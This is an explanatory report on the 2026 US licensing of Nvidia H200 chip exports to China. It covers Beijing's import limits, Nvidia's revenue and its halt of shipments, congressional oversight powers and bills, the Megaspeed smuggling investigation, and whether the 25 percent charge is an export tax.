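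### Why did deliveries stall in May?

In May, Beijing was holding back buyers that already had US licenses. It had been discouraging purchases since at least January, when Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told technology companies not to buy H200s unless necessary.

Chinese officials have said very little about this in public. The clearest explanation on the record came from an American, Lutnick, who said Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its chip industry and avoid depending on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but the anonymous sources described much the same motives.

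The worry about Chinese chipmakers is mainly long-term. Huawei would have lost few sales to H200 imports in 2026, but developers who stayed with Nvidia would be harder to win over later, when Huawei had more chips to sell. That may be why Beijing eventually let in a limited number of H200s instead of banning them.

Dependence was a reasonable concern too, because Washington had cut off supplies before. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Trump began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, during the tariff dispute, and that Nvidia's chips then disappeared from the Chinese market for a time. A company that planned its data centers around the H200 would take the same risk.

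China's objections to the US conditions are harder to assess. The Decoder links the fear of tampering partly to the requirement that chips pass through the United States. People outside Nvidia do handle some of the chips there during the laboratory test, but none of the reports contains evidence of tampering.

Beijing's later behavior suggests that this fear was not decisive. In August, Beijing let some of the chips into the mainland even though they still had to travel through the United States. It is unlikely to have let its largest internet companies install thousands of them if it was convinced they were compromised. Beijing more likely allowed small, controlled imports to relieve a shortage without giving Nvidia the market back.

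### The first deliveries

On July 14, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that chips had shipped, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments" of H200s and equivalent chips had taken place under the licenses. He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

He gave no number, and "trivial" is the judgment of the official whose bureau had issued the licenses. His statement covered mainland China and Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, so some of the chips he described may not have reached the mainland.

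More definite news came in August, when Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received H200s as Beijing loosened its import block (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Chinese authorities were granting import licenses case by case, much as BIS was doing with U.S. export licenses.

These permits covered only a small part of what Washington had approved. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside mainland China. It puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 reported in May. BIS may have raised some limits since then, or the press figures may be approximate.

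By November, several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For a company with a US allowance of 75,000, that is about 13 percent. A training run that would take about 39 days on 75,000 H200s would take more than nine months on 10,000.

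### What did Nvidia earn from the sales?

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, gave the $2.4 billion figure on an earnings call on November 17. She was also interim chief executive, because Huang had resigned the week before. She described the sales as "licensed Hopper data center products", which include the H200 but could also include others, such as the H20.

Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Licensed sales to China were therefore about 2 percent of revenue, about a tenth of the share McGuire estimates China had before the export controls.

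The Chinese sales also exceeded what Nvidia had told investors to expect. In August it forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-center computing products to China. Revenue exceeded the midpoint of that forecast by $7.8 billion, and the Chinese sales could account for almost a third of the difference. Although ByteDance and Tencent had already received chips, Nvidia was evidently unwilling to assume that Beijing's permits would continue.

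The 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would be $600 million if customs officials valued them at their sale price. The actual amount could be lower, because importers pay the tariff on the chips' value at the US border, before the final sale.

### How many chips would $2.4 billion buy?

Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold, so the number depends on the price:

Number of chips = revenue ÷ average price per chip

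On October 21, a Chinese university published the result of a purchase of two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). That is about $65,600 per card at the exchange rate implied by Caixin's conversion of Nvidia's $2.4 billion to about 16 billion yuan.

That price is probably far higher than what Nvidia charged ByteDance or Tencent, because a university buying two cards pays a dealer's markup and gets no volume discount, and the chips were scarce. Warren's staff estimated the total value of the sales, which implies a price of about $35,000 per chip, though the staff may have assumed a different number of chips. The last row of the table uses a lower price to show how much the answer could change.

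| Assumed price per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion | Share of the 579,868 licensed by May |
|---|---|---|
| $65,600 (university purchase) | about 37,000 | 6% |
| $35,000 (from the Senate staff estimate) | about 69,000 | 12% |
| $25,000 (illustration) | 96,000 | 17% |

The middle row is the most plausible. It also fits the report that several companies had about 10,000 chips each, since seven such companies would have 70,000. The match is loose because Reuters did not give the number of companies or exact delivery dates.

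These calculations assume that all the revenue came from H200 sales. The number of H200s would be lower if the revenue also included servers, networking equipment or other parts. If it included cheaper H20s, it would represent more chips overall but less computing power for training.

Even 96,000 H200s would have added only about 3 percent to the compute that Chinese companies could use in the spring, compared with about 21 percent for the full licensed quantity.

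Prices inside China suggest that weak demand was not the reason so few chips were delivered. EconoTimes reported that by late October, a quote for an eight-chip H200 server was roughly three times as high as a year earlier. Buyers may not have paid that much, and a worldwide shortage of parts could also have raised the quote, but sellers would not normally triple their prices if Chinese companies had lost interest in the chip.

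### The chips in Hong Kong

In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Two people familiar with the matter gave the figure (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that many chips would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion, at least six times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kessler had said in July that very few chips had reached Hong Kong or the mainland, so nearly all 600,000 would have had to arrive in under four months. Shipping them under license would also have incurred a tariff of several billion dollars.

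The figures can be reconciled if Nvidia had not yet recorded the sales, perhaps because it still owned the chips or buyers had not accepted them. The sources may also have been describing chips that companies had permission to keep in Hong Kong, including some that had not arrived. They could have confused the two because the reported stock is close to the total number of H200s that BIS had licensed by May. The report is reasonable evidence that Beijing was holding up a large quantity of chips, but the 600,000 figure needs confirmation.

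Chips kept in Hong Kong would be of little use to Chinese AI companies. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them could draw 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and other server parts. Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong could not power the chips that had to stay there. Large numbers of them would be useful only if Beijing let them into the mainland or their owners could send them elsewhere.

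### Why did Nvidia stop shipping?

Kress said on the November call that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say whether the decision was permanent, AsiaOne reported, and Nvidia has given no reason for it.

The new information in her statement was that shipments had ended. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) drew attention to the forecast of no Chinese revenue, but that was less informative, because Nvidia had made the same assumption in August and then sold $2.4 billion of chips.

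Beijing's import limits are one likely reason Nvidia stopped sending chips in November. If hundreds of thousands of chips were already waiting for permission to enter the mainland, Nvidia had little reason to send more and pay a tariff on them. But Beijing had been restricting imports all year, so its limits do not explain the timing.

The change of leadership fits the timing better. Huang had fought to keep the Chinese market, and said in April that giving it up would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI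 Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Caixin described the new management as much more cautious about China.

Pressure from Washington may have contributed to the halt. The government issued new export rules the day before the call, and another company was under investigation over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips. The release of the license records could not have prompted the halt, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee published them on November 19, two days after the call.

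The most likely explanation combines these causes. Beijing had kept the business small, so Nvidia had little to lose by giving it up, and new managers facing political trouble in Washington had less reason than Huang to defend it. No Nvidia executive has confirmed this.

### What the deliveries mean for the May dispute

Beijing did more than Congress to stall the first sales. BIS licensed the chips despite the senators' objections. Lutnick said in April that Beijing had not yet let companies buy them, and that explanation holds up fairly well.

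His assurance that no chips had been sold was accurate about deliveries in May, but Kessler confirmed the first shipments less than three months later. The assurance was a poor guide to what the licenses would allow by autumn.

Based on the figures for the autumn quarter, at most a sixth of the 579,868 approved H200s reached Chinese data centers. This weakens Schumer's warning about the US lead in AI, which depended on large deliveries that Beijing prevented.

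Beijing's import limits were a protection the United States did not control. Beijing had its own reasons for them and could relax them if Chinese companies fell too far behind or Chinese chipmakers failed to meet demand. The November halt made this less of a concern for future shipments, but Kress did not say what would happen to any chips already in Hong Kong. If the stock there is close to 600,000, Beijing could still let Chinese companies have most of the compute that the senators objected to in May.

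## What could members of Congress do about the licenses?

Some members of Congress had a legal right to see BIS's license files, and a committee majority could publish them. Stopping the licenses against the administration's wishes would have taken a new law, and none of the main bills had become law by early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three of them into the annual defense bill. That package would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, but BIS could still license the H200 case by case.

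Opponents of the sales could expect little help from the courts. ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually rely on when they ask a judge to overturn an agency's decision (U.S. Code, *§ 4820. Enforcement* and the section after it). The exemption also meant BIS did not have to invite public comment before adopting the January rule.

### Statements and letters

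Any member can criticize a license in public, but BIS does not have to respond. Schumer urged Trump in December 2025 to reverse his decision on the H200, and about five weeks later BIS made the chip easier to license. In September 2026 he held a news conference with Warren and Andy Kim about Trump's latest meeting with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Statements like these matter mainly if they persuade other members to vote for a law, or if they make a sale embarrassing for the White House.

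A letter is more useful for getting facts, because members can use it to ask an official exact questions, and it leaves a record of whether the official answered. But the deadline in Coons's letter to Lutnick had no legal force.

### Who can demand the license files?

Under ECRA, the Commerce Department must hand over licensing information, including companies' applications, when "the chairman or ranking minority member" of a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" asks for it. The member does not need a vote or the majority party's consent.

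The act does not specify which committees have appropriate jurisdiction. It does require the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before changing the export regulations, so those two have the clearest claim to jurisdiction. Warren was the ranking member on Banking and Meeks on Foreign Affairs. Kim probably qualified too, as the senior Democrat on a Banking subcommittee that covers national security and trade.

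Schumer and Coons were in a weaker position than Warren and Meeks, who could point to a legal duty. Schumer led the Senate's Democrats, but the act gives party leaders no right to the files. Coons was a ranking member, but of the subcommittee that funds the Defense Department. He could have argued that this was close enough, since the department helps review license applications, but the connection is weak. He questioned Lutnick in April as an ordinary member of the subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department. Lutnick could decline the request in Coons's letter.

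Even with that right, Coons probably could not have got BIS's plans for future licenses, which he also asked about. ECRA covers information that the government has "obtained", such as a license application or a shipping record.

The act also requires the department to keep licensing information confidential unless the secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Lutnick therefore had a legal reason not to give Coons a number in an open hearing, but he also had the power to release it. He could also have answered in private, because the act's confidentiality rules do not authorize withholding information from Congress.

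Members can also ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the licenses. ECRA gives the office access to the files but lets it share confidential details only with Congress.

#### What Warren and Meeks asked for

On December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales, Warren and Meeks invoked ECRA in a letter to Kessler, the head of BIS. They asked him to respond by January 12 with information about the decision, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), from Congressman Gregory Meeks's office. The act entitled them to license applications, approvals and conditions, and to the evidence behind each decision. They also called for a briefing before BIS approved any H200 license.

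They argued that the licenses would go against ECRA. Under the act, US policy is to restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". But this is a statement of policy, and it leaves the administration to judge which contributions are significant.

Nvidia had applied three days earlier to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, so BIS already had an application it could hand over. But an answer by January 12 could hardly have included approvals, because BIS adopted its new policy later that week and Nvidia reported its first license in February.

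No public document shows what Warren and Meeks received. BIS said in November that it had kept Congress informed, but Inquisitr's account of the statement does not identify the members informed or give dates. The lawmakers' silence is poor evidence that BIS ignored them, because ECRA forbids members acting on their own to disclose confidential license information, such as the buyers' names.

The lawmakers chose the January 12 deadline for their request themselves. ECRA's disclosure rules set no deadline and no penalty for a late or partial reply. The rules also give lawmakers a right to information but not to briefings, so Kessler could issue licenses without meeting them first.

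#### How Mast could publish the records

A committee can disclose confidential license information only if "the full committee determines" that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. In practice that takes a majority, so Meeks needed Republican votes to publish the files, although he could demand them without Republican help.

Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, could not publish the documents alone either, because ECRA requires a committee vote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) credits the November 19 release to "his authorities" under the act and does not mention a vote, but Inquisitr reports that committee members voted that day to make the documents public.

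The same law was in force in May, when Schumer and Coons objected. The six-month wait for the records was probably due more to politics, or to when BIS handed them over, than to any legal obstacle.

### Subpoenas and money

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. The majority party controls subpoenas in congressional committees, so Democrats could not subpoena Lutnick or Nvidia without Republican support. Enforcement is also slow when the witness is a senior official. Congress can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

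Witnesses often appear without a subpoena. In November 2026, Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, voluntarily agreed to interviews with three House committees, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). In early December, senators voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skipped a hearing on December 17, according to a headline published alongside Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

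Congress also sets BIS's budget and can attach conditions to it. For example, it could forbid the bureau to spend money on processing H200 licenses. But that ban would be a law, so it would need to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Cutting the bureau's overall budget could backfire, because the bureau also checks buyers and investigates smuggling.

In January 2026 lawmakers were pushing to give BIS more money and technical staff. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* reported that a pending spending package would give the bureau $235 million. Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, and Kamlager-Dove were also about to introduce the BIS STRENGTH Act, which would let the bureau appoint 25 technical experts at competitive pay. Kamlager-Dove said the loss of career experts had "significantly undermined" the bureau's ability to run export controls.

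### What would the main bills do to an H200 license?

Four bills took different approaches, from refusing licenses outright to tracking the chips after export.

| Bill | Main supporters | Effect on an H200 license | Votes and status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act | Pete Ricketts (R), Chris Coons (D) | Commerce would have to refuse it for 30 months | Not in the group of bills chosen for the defense package |
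| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | American buyers would get the first chance to buy the chips | Negotiators dropped it from the fiscal 2026 defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (R), Jim Banks (R), Gregory Meeks (D), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Congress would have 30 days to try to block it | House committee approved it 42–2; chosen for the defense package |
| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (R), Tom Cotton (R), Bill Foster (D) | Commerce could issue it but would require location tracking or inventory monitoring | House committee approved it in March 2026; chosen for the defense package |

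#### Refusing the licenses

Coons had helped write the strictest of the four bills, the SAFE Chips Act. He and Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would have required Commerce, for 30 months, to refuse licenses to China for any chip more advanced than those it already allowed, and the H200 was well above that level.

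Meeks introduced a House bill that month to ban sales of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200, to China and other countries of concern. When his committee voted on Mast's bill in January, it had not taken up Meeks's, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

#### Putting American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would give American companies first refusal on advanced chips by preventing their export to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, "if there is unmet demand from American companies" (Senator Jim Banks's office, *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say*, 2026).

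The January rule has a similar condition. BIS can change that rule, but it could not drop a requirement that Congress had written into law.

The bill's effect on the H200 licenses would have depended on how many American companies still wanted the chip. If McGuire is right that Nvidia can barely meet American demand, the bill could have blocked many of them. It would have done little if American buyers had switched to Blackwell and left H200s unsold.

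The Senate included the measure in its fiscal 2026 defense bill in October 2025, but House and Senate negotiators removed it before the bill became law. Nvidia had opposed the measure and, Faisal writes, lobbied against it with White House backing. At a hearing in December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

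#### Giving Congress a chance to object

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025. It borrows from the law on foreign arms sales, which gives Congress notice of large sales and a chance to stop them. The first draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". It set two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need a license, which Congress could block through a joint resolution, and chips above the higher one could not go to China.

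The H200 fell between the two thresholds. Meeks said he wished the bill "directly prohibited the sale of H200s", but he supported it because it would delay those sales and let Congress review them. He also said it would stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years.

A joint resolution is hard to use against a president who wants the sale. It must pass both chambers, and the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

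The 30-day wait would not have delayed the H200 much, since Nvidia says the chip's review and licensing took more than half a year. Early notice could matter more, because Congress would have learned of proposed sales before Nvidia shipped any chips, without a ranking member having to ask for the files.

#### Tracking the chips

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill, and Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Senate version. The bill would require the Commerce Department to establish "chip security mechanisms" for advanced chips that American companies export, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Faisal describes these mechanisms as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

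Unlike the January rule's laboratory test, location tracking might reveal that H200s had never reached the licensed buyer's data center. It could not show what the buyer was using them for, so it would not detect, for example, a chip doing military work inside a Tencent data center.

### How far did Republicans share the objection?

Several influential Republicans opposed the H200 sales as firmly as Democrats did, but few said so when BIS was preparing to issue the first licenses. Axios reported in January that most Republicans were growing uneasy in private but avoided criticizing Trump's decision in public. One of its sources had heard no support for the policy among House Republicans.

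Mast was one of the exceptions. He told David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but added, "I advise the opposite". At a Hudson Institute event in June, he argued that computing power sold to China for civilian use "is the same compute that goes into China for military use". Coons had made a similar point to Lutnick in April. Banks said at the Hudson event that he wanted the United States to "never send" its AI chips to China.

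In the 42–2 vote, Republicans on the committee were willing to give Congress a say over future licenses, but they would not declare that Trump's decision was dangerous. Before the vote, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling the H200 to China endangers US national security. The statement would not have blocked any license, but the committee rejected it on party lines. Mast said it would "disregard" the security conditions that his bill placed on sales.

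Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted against the bill and did not explain why at the meeting. Darrell Issa of California, who voted "present", worried that the bill would make Congress a regulator. "Let me assure you: Congress is not a good regulator," he said. He wanted any congressional review to come at the start of the license process so it would not hold up chip production.

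Republicans became more outspoken in November, after Huang's resignation and new reports of smuggling. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that a bill to tighten controls might have enough support to override a veto. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said Warren and some Republicans on the Banking Committee would "put the screws to these people", even if Trump's pressure weakened his party's interest in legislation.

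Much of this anger was about other ways China could get American computing power. Cotton said he had warned the administration about smuggling and remote access. Moolenaar had opposed the H200 sales since December 2025, but his statement in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) was about Chinese companies using chips in foreign data centers. He said "our most advanced AI chips" were not for sale to China, which was true of Blackwell. A Republican could agree with both statements and still accept licensed sales of the older H200.

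#### The White House's reply

Sacks objected to Mast's bill, sharing a post on X that said it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and adding, "Correct." The post also claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill. Mast and 15 other Republicans had sponsored it, and Roll Call reported that Mast based part of the revised text on technical advice from the administration.

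The argument about flexibility deserves more attention than the one about who wrote the bill. A president who can approve or refuse chip exports can trade approval for something the United States needs, such as the materials that Lutnick wanted China to resume shipping. A fixed ban would prevent such a trade. This objection is strongest against the SAFE Chips Act, which would have given the president no choice about the H200 for 30 months. It is weaker against a review that lets him approve exports unless both chambers vote to stop him, probably by a two-thirds majority.

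Flexibility also carries the risk that worried the bills' supporters, since it allowed Trump to open the way for H200 sales without a vote in Congress.

### Where do chip controls stand in the defense bill?

Supporters of the bills turned to the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A measure included in it does not have to pass both chambers as a separate bill. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats have some influence over what goes into the package even when they are in the minority.

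In June 2026, 22 policy experts and advocates asked congressional leaders, including Schumer, to put five AI measures into the fiscal 2027 bill. Several of the signers came from conservative institutions such as the Heritage Foundation. In their letter, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), they supported treating AI chip exports like arms sales. They also opposed selling China "high-end chips" that Chinese companies could not make, which at the time would have included the H200.

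By mid-July senators were planning to include AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of foreign chipmaking equipment to China. China's embassy protested that disrupting global supply chains "serves no one's interest", according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Beijing was itself discouraging H200 purchases, but it had a clear reason to object to the MATCH Act because Chinese factories need the equipment to make their own chips.

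The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Some conservatives still wanted to keep chip controls out of the bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

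On December 3, Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this a "significant endorsement". Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal, who cites a Bloomberg report that the negotiators might release the package within days.

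The terms that Faisal describes are strict on newer chips:

- Nvidia could not sell Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which is shorter than the two years Meeks described in January.
- Chinese AI companies would face limits on using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers.
- Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- Exporters would have to use location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
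- Allied countries would have 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones.

The agreement could still fail. Both chambers have to pass the final text, and negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act at a similar stage in 2025. Trump could also veto the bill, although Congress overrode his veto of the defense bill in January 2021.

If the package becomes law, BIS could still issue H200 licenses, even though Coons called in April for an end to them. Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to block one. A review of new licenses would also do little about H200s already exported to Hong Kong.

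## What did the investigations of late 2026 add?

The investigations of late 2026 raised serious doubts about how well Nvidia and the Commerce Department checked Nvidia's customers, but revealed little about the H200 licenses. Most of the new evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China without permission. Huang testified to Congress in early December. As of December 8, Lutnick was due to testify on December 17.

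### Why did scrutiny grow?

On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and top Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (Political Wire, 2026) adds that officials were examining whether she had steered advanced chips to China. Surveillance of her had revealed a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. According to *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target* (Shanklin, 2026), Trump reportedly chose not to act on the information.

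Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship and resigned on November 12, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. He has said he does not believe that Alice Huang was a spy or that he gave her confidential information. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations. Its sources said US agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security, and that she had probably shared information rather than worked as a trained spy (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026).

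The government began investigating Megaspeed long before the news reports. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

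Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at the company. Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed and six other people in November, The Straits Times reported.

### Smuggling suspicions and licensed sales

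The Megaspeed case and the H200 licenses both involve Nvidia chips and China, but they raise different legal questions. Investigators want to know whether anyone in the Megaspeed case broke the export rules, whereas BIS approved the H200 licenses and critics say it should have refused.

| | Suspected diversion through Megaspeed | Licensed H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's customer | A cloud company in Singapore | Chinese companies or approved distributors |
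| US permission to send the chips to China | None known | BIS licenses |
| Period | Purchases from June 2024; Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025 | Licenses from February 2026; first shipments confirmed in July |
| Known value | More than $4.8 billion of purchases, with the diverted share unknown | $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the quarter to October 25, 2026 |

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about six months before Trump allowed H200 sales to China. Any chips that went from Megaspeed to China are therefore not evidence of whether Tencent or Alibaba obeyed the terms of a license. They also do not help settle what Beijing had told Nvidia by March, which Lutnick and Huang seemed to disagree about.

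The case is more relevant to the quality of the checks. Under the January rule, BIS relies on exporters for much of its information about Chinese buyers. If Nvidia failed to notice diversion by a customer that had bought billions of dollars of chips, its assurances about other customers deserve less trust.

If smuggling is more extensive than previously known, the licensed H200s would also add proportionally less to China's compute, but this is a weak argument for licensing because the government could try to stop the smuggling.

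### What did Democrats ask for?

In a November 11 letter, Warren and Coons asked Lutnick, Rubio and the White House's Stephen Miller to preserve records on exports of advanced Nvidia chips, confirm by November 17 that they had ordered this, and brief members of Congress on the security risks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The list of records includes a memorandum that reportedly went to senior officials before Trump's trip to Beijing in May and concerned the suspected intelligence operation. Huang joined that trip while Nvidia was waiting for Beijing to let customers buy H200s. If the memorandum exists, its date and recipients could show whether officials knew of the concern when they approved licenses or invited Huang.

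Warren and Coons also asked for records of Huang's conversations with Trump and of discussions about fees on chip sales. Their request covered licensing decisions in general, so it included the files that could explain how BIS chose the H200 buyers.

A day later, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Richard Neal of Massachusetts opened their own investigation. They were the ranking members of the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee, which handle taxes and tariffs. Their letter, published on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026), asked Lutnick to preserve records on the chip tariff, Nvidia's license applications and his department's contacts with the company.

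Wyden and Neal questioned whether Commerce had done "basic due diligence" on the Chinese buyers, citing the reports of approved firms with empty offices. Their question relates directly to Schumer's complaint in May about who was getting the chips.

They also argued that politics might have influenced the licenses. Trump had reportedly learned of Huang's relationship in the fall of 2025, before he allowed the H200 sales. According to the letter, Huang and Nvidia also directed at least $26 million toward Trump's priorities, such as the White House ballroom. The timing is a good reason to ask for the records, but it is not evidence that the relationship or the money changed the decision. White House officials had also given a policy reason for the sales, which was to compete with Huawei.

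Both letters asked officials to keep records but did not ask them to hand any over. That was a realistic request for members of the minority, who could not issue a subpoena. Wyden and Neal reminded Lutnick that destroying records to obstruct a congressional investigation is a crime.

### Is the 25 percent charge an export tax?

Wyden and Neal wrote that the administration was taking its share of Nvidia's sales through "what appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system". The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and Congress cannot waive that ban by passing a law. But Congress can tax imports, and the administration collects the charge as an import tariff under section 232.

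They argue that the charge is an import tariff in name only. There is no commercial reason to send chips made in Taiwan through the United States on their way to China, but the licensing policy requires it. The exemptions for most American uses and the ban on refunds fit that view.

The dates support this reading. Trump announced the 25 percent rate on December 8, 2025. Wyden and Neal refer to a section 232 report that Lutnick "allegedly transmitted" to Trump on December 22, two weeks later. If the tariff was based on that report, Trump chose the rate and the customers before he received the formal finding that imports were a threat.

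Wyden and Neal also see a contradiction in the use of section 232. Congress wrote the section to protect national security from harmful imports, but here it helps the government earn money from exports that critics consider dangerous.

The administration's defense depends on the charge being legally an import tariff. The tariff applies when a chip enters the country, and the importer owes it even if the chip never leaves. Stocktwits' *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* (2025) reported that sending the chips through the United States would let the government treat its share as an import tariff without violating the laws against export taxes. The administration appears to have given no detailed public reply to Wyden and Neal.

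A 1998 Supreme Court decision supports arguments on both sides. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the court unanimously struck down a harbor tax on exported cargo. It did not accept the tax as a fee for port services because the amount depended on the cargo's value. The H200 tariff also depends on value, which would make it hard to defend as a fee for the laboratory test or security review. But the harbor tax applied when exporters loaded their cargo to leave, while the chip tariff applies on arrival.

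The critics explain the tariff's purpose better, but it is much less certain that a court would look past its form. Nvidia pays the tariff and would be the most obvious plaintiff, but it has little reason to fight an administration that decides on its licenses.

If Wyden and Neal's argument succeeded, it would not cancel any licenses either. It could make H200s cheaper to sell to China, because Nvidia would no longer owe the 25 percent. Wyden and Neal question whether the government may profit from the sales in this way, which is separate from Schumer's and Coons's objection that the sales were dangerous.

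### What did Huang tell Congress?

Six months earlier, Warren had tried to question Huang in public, inviting him to a June 11 hearing on AI, export controls and Nvidia's business in China in a June 4 letter also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). He declined, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on Nvidia CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026). He testified in December only after the scandal had brought Republican committee chairmen into the inquiry.

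On December 1, Huang spent 11 hours in a closed interview with two House committees. In his prepared statement, he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

Meeks said that by the end of the interview Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, contrary to his earlier denials. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) describes this as a shift from the prepared statement. The reported admission is compatible with that statement, though, because the statement did not deny that anyone had smuggled chips. The admission contrasts more sharply with Nvidia's claim in December 2025 that it did not see widespread smuggling.

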